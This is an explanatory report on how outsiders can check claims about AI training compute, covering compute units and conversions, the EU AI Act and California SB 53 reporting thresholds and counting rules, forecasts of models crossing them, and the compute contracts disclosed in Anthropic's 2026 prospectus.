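# Checking claims about AI training compute: what public infrastructure deals show and what they leave out

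## Units of computing power and the kinds of claim made about it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers rarely publish it for their most advanced models, but they and their suppliers do announce data centres, chip orders and cloud contracts, often worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments have begun to use training compute to decide which models to regulate. An outsider, meaning anyone without access to a developer's records, staff or machines, usually has to start from an infrastructure deal and work out which chips are running, which developer is using them, how much of that developer's capacity went into one training run, and what the resulting model can do.

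An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Many of the public figures on this subject come from databases kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to its guide *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which houses computers for the developer OpenAI, will need about as much electricity as the city of Seattle and cost about $32 billion to build and equip. The chips inside such a site can do several quite different jobs, which causes most of the difficulty outsiders have in checking claims about training compute.

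### Training, experiments and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. Computers run an example through the model, measure how far the output is from the desired one, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. For a language model, the examples are passages of text totaling trillions of words. Most of the computation has usually gone into this general stage, which developers call pre-training. Post-training then adapts the model to conversation, step-by-step reasoning and other uses.

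The final training run is the run, or sequence of runs, that produces the model a company releases. Before it, as Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a developer tries out ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. R&D compute includes all of this work and the final run. At the three companies for which Denain and Wu had figures, final runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending.

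Inference is the running of a trained model to produce outputs. Every chatbot answer requires inference, so a popular product needs a great deal of it. Developers also use inference for training, such as when they have one model write training data for another. They do the same in reinforcement learning, a method in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, warned in 2025 that techniques like these are breaking down the boundary between training and deployment. The three categories remain useful, but a developer and a regulator might classify the same chip-hours differently.

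### From watts to operations

Chips store most of the numbers in a model as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits and an exponent. A FLOP is one floating-point operation. The text of the European Union's AI Act on the European Commission's website defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Nearly all the operations counted in practice are multiplications and additions, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOP.

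Operations also differ in precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Epoch AI counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Under this convention, a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can log up to twice as many FLOP on the same chips in the same time, because chips work faster on shorter numbers.

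FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed. The notation can be confusing because chip makers write "FLOPS" for the speed, while many authors write "FLOPs" for the plural of the amount. Nvidia lists its H100 chip at 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillion operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic. That figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips certain values set to zero. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity, so the relevant figure for training is half as large, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

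The H100 has become the standard for comparing chips, and a stock of mixed hardware can be measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total peak 8-bit speed. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e (Epoch AI, 2026). The unit reflects only peak speed, so an Nvidia H800 counts the same as an H100. Denain and Wu note that the H800 matches the H100's peak but has slower links to memory and to other chips, so they assume it is less efficient in training.

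Power is the quantity outsiders most often see. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. IT power is the electrical power that a data centre's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other building loads. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. Epoch AI's figure is about 1,450 watts of IT power per chip, which includes the chip's share of the server, network and other computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses bring the whole facility to roughly 1,700 to 2,000 watts per chip at peak, using the default overheads of 20 to 40% in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres. So "a gigawatt" can mean noticeably different amounts of computing, depending on whether the speaker counts only the chips, all the computing equipment or the whole facility.

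The units connect as follows:

> IT power ÷ IT power per chip = chips; chips × speed relative to an H100 = H100e; H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = peak FLOP/s; peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of training = FLOP

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30 to 50% for large runs according to Epoch AI. The conversions up to peak FLOP/s require only the power figure, the type of chip and its specifications. The last conversion, to total training compute, also requires the run's length and utilisation, which can't be determined from a photograph of a building or an electricity permit.

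### What each figure can answer

One can infer little about computing power from a dollar figure without knowing what the money is for. Epoch AI puts the cost of building a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. At that rate, $40 billion builds a little over a gigawatt, or about a million H100e with the mix of Nvidia chips that Epoch AI assumes for the end of 2025. If the $40 billion is rent instead, it pays for about 460,000 H100e over five years, less than half as many. This assumes a price of $2 per H100e-hour, near the middle of the range that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes for Anthropic in 2024.

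A gigawatt figure measures how much equipment a site or a company can run at once, but not how fast that equipment is, because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold each year. OpenAI reported a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of that range comes from uncertainty about whether OpenAI meant IT power or facility power (Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million. The agreement is reassuring, although both results describe the whole fleet rather than any one model.

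Chip counts mean little without the name of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that an Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic has about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which come to only 470,000 H100e. Even the name can mislead. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two graphics processors, and the NVL72 server holds 36 superchips, or 72 processors. In the experience of Epoch AI's analysts, industry sources who speak of 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 processors, so a reader who took the phrase to mean superchips would double the total.

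A FLOP figure measures how much computation one model took, but doesn't describe the machines used. Ten thousand chips running for a hundred days do the same work as a hundred thousand identical chips running for ten, provided utilisation is equal. Legislators have set their thresholds in FLOP, which is also the unit furthest from what companies announce when they sign deals.

### One headline taken apart

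Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "Larkspur's $40 billion, one-gigawatt data centre will train an AI ten times as powerful". The company and deal are invented, but the headline is of a familiar type, and it contains four claims and an inference.

The $40 billion is a compute commitment, meaning that Larkspur has announced plans or signed a contract to buy, lease or rent capacity. The figure describes future spending, which may depend on financing and may shrink. For example, Crusoe, a data centre builder, cut its plans for a campus at Goodnight, Texas, from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

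Installed capacity means chips that are in place and powered. Most announced sites do not yet have the installed capacity that a phrase like "one-gigawatt data centre" suggests, because large campuses open in stages over months or years. Even chips that their makers have sold may be sitting in a warehouse or a half-finished hall. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips worldwide by the end of 2025. It guessed that 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two, a difference of more than twice OpenAI's entire fleet.

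Calling computing power "Larkspur's" is a claim about allocation, which is how installed capacity is divided among users and among training, experiments and inference. A data centre's ownership and location don't establish who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to its competitor xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large clusters are available to remote users through the cloud. Even if Larkspur is the sole tenant, it still has to divide the chips among the model it is training, experiments for the next one, and its existing customers. A company with a successful product might use most of a new site for inference.

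"Will train" is a claim that a particular model took, or will take, a certain number of FLOP to train. Larkspur might use the full gigawatt for a month or a tenth of it for three months, and the totals would differ more than threefold. The total also depends on what one counts, so two honest accountants could report different numbers for the same project. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded versions of the model because nothing from them explicitly enters the final one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says a developer should count all the compute a project uses.

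The remaining phrase, "ten times as powerful", is the inference. It may mean that the new site has ten times the peak speed of Larkspur's old one, or that the new model will take ten times the FLOP of its predecessor to train. Neither measures what the model can do. More pre-training compute goes with better prediction of text, so the Joint Research Centre treats compute as a useful advance indicator of capability. But it cautions that compute does not reliably predict performance on any individual task. Better methods also let a later model reach the same level with fewer operations.

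Each of the four claims can be true while the next is false. Larkspur may sign the contract and never fill the building, or fill it and rent it out. The earlier claims do set an upper limit on a training run, because a run cannot use more operations than its chips can perform in the time available. That limit holds for the developer only if the outsider has found all the capacity the developer uses, so a low figure for one site proves little about a company that also rents from four cloud providers.

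### Who is asking

Outsiders differ in which of these claims they care about. People who live near a planned site mostly ask about electricity bills, grid reliability, water and pollution. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that electricity use becomes a policy problem only when it causes such harm. For these questions, facility power matters more than IT power, and the number of FLOP used to train a model doesn't help. Actual consumption also matters, because Epoch AI reports that the data centres it tracks typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

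Investors start from the commitment. They want to know whether the developer can pay for it and whether the capacity will earn enough to justify the expense, so they care how computing power is split between inference, which brings in revenue, and research, which does not yet. Companies' disclosures to investors also give others evidence about compute. Two of the three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending because they were listing their shares in Hong Kong.

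A rival state wants to know where the large sites are, how soon they will run and whose models they will serve. The sites are comparatively easy to locate. Epoch AI observes that the cooling equipment of a gigawatt-scale site is large enough to spot in satellite images, which makes a secret project on that scale hard to sustain. The images do not show who is using the chips or for what purpose.

Researchers who study the pace of AI progress need to know how much computing power is allocated to R&D and how many FLOP individual runs use, because they want to relate computing power to capability over time. Regulators also need the FLOP of individual runs, but for them the figure affects a developer's legal duties. The Joint Research Centre divides the regulators' task into checking the amounts that developers declare and finding large runs that nobody declared. A regulator without powers of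 inspection has to attempt both with much the same public evidence as the researchers.

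## Why governments track training compute and what developers must report

To identify the AI models that need oversight, the European Union and California both start with the number of operations used to train them. Regulators could instead test every model or go by its number of users. The reasons for starting with training operations have a lot to do with the hardware that performs them.

### The case for watching chips

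Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is easier for governments to regulate than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. A large training run is detectable because it takes thousands of chips, usually in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are also quantifiable and excludable, meaning that a supplier or government can keep them from a particular buyer. Only a few companies design AI chips, manufacture them, or build the lithography machines that print their circuits, so a government has few firms to deal with.

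According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties could help governments see what developers are doing, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules. For the first purpose, their proposals included estimating developers' present and future capabilities from public information about their compute, and requiring developers and cloud providers to report the compute used in training. The 19 authors disagreed considerably about which proposals were desirable. They also wrote that the approach could fail because better algorithms and chips could put dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller projects, some specialised models may be dangerous at low compute, and developers would have a reason to evade the rules. Reporting could also expose commercial or strategic secrets.

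Quantifiability seems the most doubtful of these properties. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That describes a hall full of chips fairly well, but it is less accurate for the compute used to train a particular model, because someone first has to decide which chip-hours count toward that model. Most of the difficulty in the laws below comes from that decision.

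### How much warning a deal gives

Regulators are interested in compute commitments because a developer typically announces a large site one to three years before its chips are running. That gives regulators time to hire staff and ask what the developer intends to do. No reporting rule gives them as much notice. Even the EU's rule, which can apply before training starts, applies only once the developer has planned a specific model.

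The warning is mainly about the very largest developers, though. A site with a million H100e, or roughly a gigawatt of IT power, that trained a single model at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three and a half hours and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about a day and a half. A developer could reach 10²⁶ in 90 days with around 16,000 H100e, which need only about 16 megawatts. A rental contract of that size might never make the news. A regulator that follows the big deals therefore learns who will be far above the thresholds, but can easily miss a company that is about to cross one.

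### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply those duties. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

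Under the guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. One exception is a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech.

The Act itself sets the threshold for the heavier duties at 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this class, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below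 the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking compute, because any later training it does on the model adds to the total. The notification includes the number of FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it.

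Providers may choose how to estimate that number. The guidelines describe two common methods. The first multiplies the chips' peak speed by utilisation and time, as in the earlier conversion from power to FLOP. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a language model whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a peak speed of 989 teraFLOPS, the chip's 16-bit rate, and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to roughly 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The other method uses the design of the model:

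> FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Either way, the estimate should be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. The number is reported to two significant figures, but a provider that reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ could have used anything between 1.6 and 3.0 × 10²⁵. A provider with an honest estimate of 7.7 × 10²⁴ does not have to submit a notification, even though the true figure might be just over the threshold.

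The general rule is that developers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. They must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model produces, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, exploratory research that only taught its staff something, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, which means training one model to imitate another.

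A company that modifies another company's model usually becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Often it won't know the original figure. If it can't estimate one, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were that large.

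Developers report the FLOP figure to the European Commission, which must protect trade secrets. The guidelines do not ask anyone to publish the figure, and they do not provide for routine recalculation. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself and, since 2 August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

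The EU postponed many duties when it amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to information requests it had sent in late August. The requests concerned safety and security measures and are not evidence that the Commission has checked any company's FLOP count.

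### California and the other American states

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Both integer and floating-point operations count, so a developer can't get under the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

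Those large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not include the number of operations. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models, which don't focus on FLOP either.

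An outsider can therefore learn from a company's compliance that it considers its model to be above 10²⁶ operations, but not by how much. If a company gives no sign of complying, it may have trained a smaller model or counted operations differently. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, and the law protects certain employees who report them, so an insider might be the most likely person to challenge a company's count.

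| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| Who counts | The provider, starting before pre-training | The developer, including compute it intends to use |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Included | Included |
| Synthetic data | Included unless publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
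| Modification by another company | That company usually becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | No separate threshold |
| Who receives the FLOP figure | The Commission | The reporting duties do not call for one |
| Is the figure published? | Not required | Not required |
| Who can check | The Commission, which can demand information and fine | The attorney general, when enforcing the law |

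New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2025 bill also applied only to large developers of frontier models, and it had a dollar threshold, which California's bill then lacked, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's computing records could recalculate the FLOP, but an audit confined to safety procedures would not check the developer's own count.

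Other lawmakers have borrowed California's thresholds. A Utah bill, HB 286, set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. Its original text would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as third-party audits, which could have put laws like Illinois's in doubt. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released a summary of a revised version, though not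 yet the full text. The revision would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

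### One model, three honest totals

A legal threshold is less useful when people counting in good faith can reach different totals for the same model. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded versions and recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations because storing the results would take too much memory. It reasons that repeating a calculation does not make the model more capable. It would also accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* calls the Forum's exclusions loopholes and argues that developers will find ways to move more of their work into any activity the law exempts.

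In this example, Larkspur, the invented developer from the earlier headline, has kept perfect records of a new model. The figures below are also invented and are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | All project compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Generating private synthetic data | – | 2.4 | 2.4 |
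| Recomputation | – | – | 1.0 |
| An abandoned version | – | – | 1.5 |
| Training a parent model for distillation | – | – | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **8.2** | **10.6** | **16.1** |

The Forum's principles do not mention synthetic data, so a developer could follow them and leave it out, as the first column does. Larkspur's model then took 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold, but under the Commission's rules it took 1.06 × 10²⁶, which is above it. Larkspur could report either figure honestly and without error. California's law does not settle which one applies, because it counts "computing for the original training run" without specifying whether that includes making the data for the run. In the EU, the model would need a notification on any of the three counts, but for a model trained with a tenth of the compute, the need for a notification would depend on which count was used.

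The Commission's rules also have gaps. Read literally, the exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data would let Larkspur bring its total back down to 8.2 by publishing its dataset. *Practical Principles* also exempts free public resources, but suggests that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in about the six months before the project began.

The two approaches differ most on distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. According to the paper, that figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which V3 learned. The Commission would also leave out the parent model's training, and would count only the compute used to generate private data with it. There is a reasonable case for this,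 because one parent can be used to train many models, and adding its full training compute to each model's total would count the same operations several times. But the exemption means that a model can gain much of its ability from compute that doesn't appear in its total.

*Practical Principles* recommends that developers submit an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. This seems more useful than trying to agree on one perfect definition. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento could each use the rows of Larkspur's table to add up the items that their own law counts, which they could not do with a single total, even an accurate one. The paper also recommends a separate threshold for cost, because data written by people takes no computation but is more expensive than data from a model, which takes a lot.

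### How many models will cross the thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as developers acquire more computing power. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to forecast how many. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the two years after that. They then divided the training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets, were:

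| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

The method matched past data fairly well, giving 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI's count was 24. The ranges matter more than the medians because several inputs are guesses. For example, the growth rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and Kumar and Manning describe the weights as subjective. Their data also cover only models that Epoch AI considers notable, so the medians are probably too low.

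These are not forecasts of how many models each law will cover. Some models will never reach the EU market, and companies that make large modifications to models could also become regulated providers.

So far there is little data to check the forecast against. When Kumar and Manning published it in April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Developers had released six of the 30 in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the forecast's median but within its range. There is no official count for 2026 because neither the EU nor California requires anyone to publish the figures.

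Outsiders' counts do not always agree either. In an article on California's law, the think tank Brookings says that no current model meets the 10²⁶ threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. That is hard to reconcile with the two models counted before the law passed. Even GPT-4o, the largest 2024 release in Kumar and Manning's data, was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a factor of three below the threshold.

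Regulators could keep the number of regulated models stable by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with wide ranges around those medians. However, developers would need to know how much compute their competitors had used to apply a moving threshold, whereas they can check a fixed one against their own records. The regulator would have to collect the compute figure for the largest run and publish either that figure or the resulting threshold. The EU has a simpler option for now, because the AI Act lets the Commission adjust the 10²⁵ threshold as technology changes.

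## What an announced compute deal commits anyone to

Developers can keep their FLOP totals private, but a company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors what it owes. In the United States, it discloses this in a prospectus filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as part of Form S-1. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

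The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and the SEC doesn't vouch for its accuracy. Still, investors can sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, so its figures are better evidence than those in a press release.

### From letter of intent to take-or-pay

A letter of intent sets out what two companies hope to agree on later. It usually contains no binding duty to buy or deliver, so either company can drop the plan at little cost. An outsider can conclude that the two have discussed a project of about the stated size, but shouldn't count any chips toward a total. An option binds only the seller. The buyer can take more capacity on agreed terms, but may never do so.

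"Up to" gives the most a buyer might spend under a deal. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, could cost it up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can end them early and pay far less. Other deals set a minimum purchase. The strict form is take-or-pay, where the buyer owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes this arrangement in Anthropic's contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and pay any shortfall. If it used only $80 billion worth of capacity, it would owe Amazon the other $30 billion.

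An outsider can use a take-or-pay minimum to infer how much money the supplier will receive if it delivers and the buyer stays solvent. The outsider can't use it to work out how many chips the money buys, because the price is usually secret, or when during the ten years most of the chips will arrive.

An equipment lease covers particular machines for a fixed period. Anthropic has five-year leases with Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google design its TPU chips, and the rent comes to about $161.2 billion before interest. Neither company can cancel except on default. A lease like this is more useful for estimating the number of chips than a minimum cloud-spending commitment, because it at least identifies the type of hardware, while Anthropic doesn't break down its Amazon spending by type of chip.

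The buyer starts to owe money only once delivery conditions are met. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver, and the cloud company Nscale can bill only for capacity that Anthropic has received and accepted. Much of Anthropic's $41.3 billion contract with Lambda, another cloud company, depends on a data centre that Lambda did not yet have the right to use. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the contract if Lambda does not secure the lease in time.

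The headline sum of a compute deal is less certain if the buyer can terminate the contract, and the capacity is less certain if the supplier can. The SpaceX contract gives both parties that right.

### Anthropic's contracts

The table below follows a list that Tom's Hardware compiled from the October prospectus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The Google figure is the higher minimum from the 2 November amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

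| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five-year leases, some running in 2026 and more from 2027 | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
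| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Only for a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
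| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda lacks a building in time; otherwise only for a breach or missed deliveries |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |

The SpaceX sum is about the same size as Google's $121.3 billion minimum but is a much weaker commitment. Anthropic owes Google the full minimum as long as Google delivers, but it can end the SpaceX deal early. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the SpaceX capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic gave notice when the later initial period ended in March 2027, it would stop paying around the end of June. It would owe at most about $25 billion for the period from November 2026 to that date, or roughly a fifth of the headline figure.

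The SpaceX deal is a weaker commitment than the cloud deals, but it may matter more for estimating Anthropic's computing power in 2027. Sean spreads the three cloud minimums evenly over their terms and gets $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, or about $34 billion in total. SpaceX alone would receive about $37 billion a year at the full rate. Anthropic may well spend more than the minimums, so SpaceX won't necessarily be its largest supplier. But an analyst who ignored the SpaceX deal because it is easy to cancel could miss a lot of capacity that Anthropic is using.

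The long contracts also leave out capacity that Anthropic rents at short notice. Its compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $9.86 billion. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that about $5 billion of this was for short-term capacity, which costs considerably more than capacity under multi-year agreements. Adding up only the long-term minimums would have missed about half of that quarter's costs.

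These quarterly costs are better evidence of present capacity than any of the commitments, because Anthropic records the expense as the computing power becomes available. The prospectus also divides compute spending between serving customers and other work, but not for each contract.

### Why the totals ran from $517 billion to $900.9 billion

Between September and 10 November 2026, journalists and Anthropic published at least seven different totals for the company's commitments. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gave one of the lowest. Reuters, which had seen a confidential draft of the prospectus, reported on 29 September "at least $518 billion" over a decade with six partners (republished by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*).

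Figures in the Reuters report add up to the $518 billion. Google's minimum was then $111.1 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $31.4 billion. Adding $161.2 billion for Broadcom's leases, $84.5 billion for SpaceX and $20 billion for AMD gives $518.2 billion. The SpaceX figure was a maximum, so "at least" was misleading. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom amounts make up 80% of the total, which matches the share Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

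The public prospectus that appeared on 26 October left the overall total blank, so reporters calculated their own. *Fortune* published two totals on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added the estimate for later TPU capacity to $417 billion of contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Tom's Hardware added up every deal in the table above, using a slightly lower minimum for Google, and got $782 billion to $807 billion. MarketWatch also got $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautioned against treating that figure as a measure of fixed liabilities.

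On 2 November, Anthropic put its compute commitments at $895.4 billion, a figure it had previously left blank. The total rose to $900.9 billion in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Published | Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | The Information | $517 billion | Deals struck over 11 months |
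| 29 September | CNA, from Reuters | $518 billion | Six suppliers, with SpaceX at its maximum |
| 26 October | Forlini | $542–567 billion | Contracts plus an estimate for later TPUs |
| 26 October | Kahn | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| After 26 October | Tom's Hardware | $782–807 billion | All named deals, mixing minimums, maximums and estimates |
| 2 November | Anthropic, in its first amendment | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases, without the estimates |
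| 10 November | Anthropic, in its second amendment | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

The top of the Tom's Hardware range is $289 billion higher than the Reuters total. The estimate for later TPU capacity accounts for $150 billion of the difference, and Nscale and Lambda, which were not among the six partners, add $86 billion. The other $53 billion comes from larger figures for Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, including $36 billion for SpaceX. Only this $53 billion clearly represents growth in deals that Reuters had already counted.

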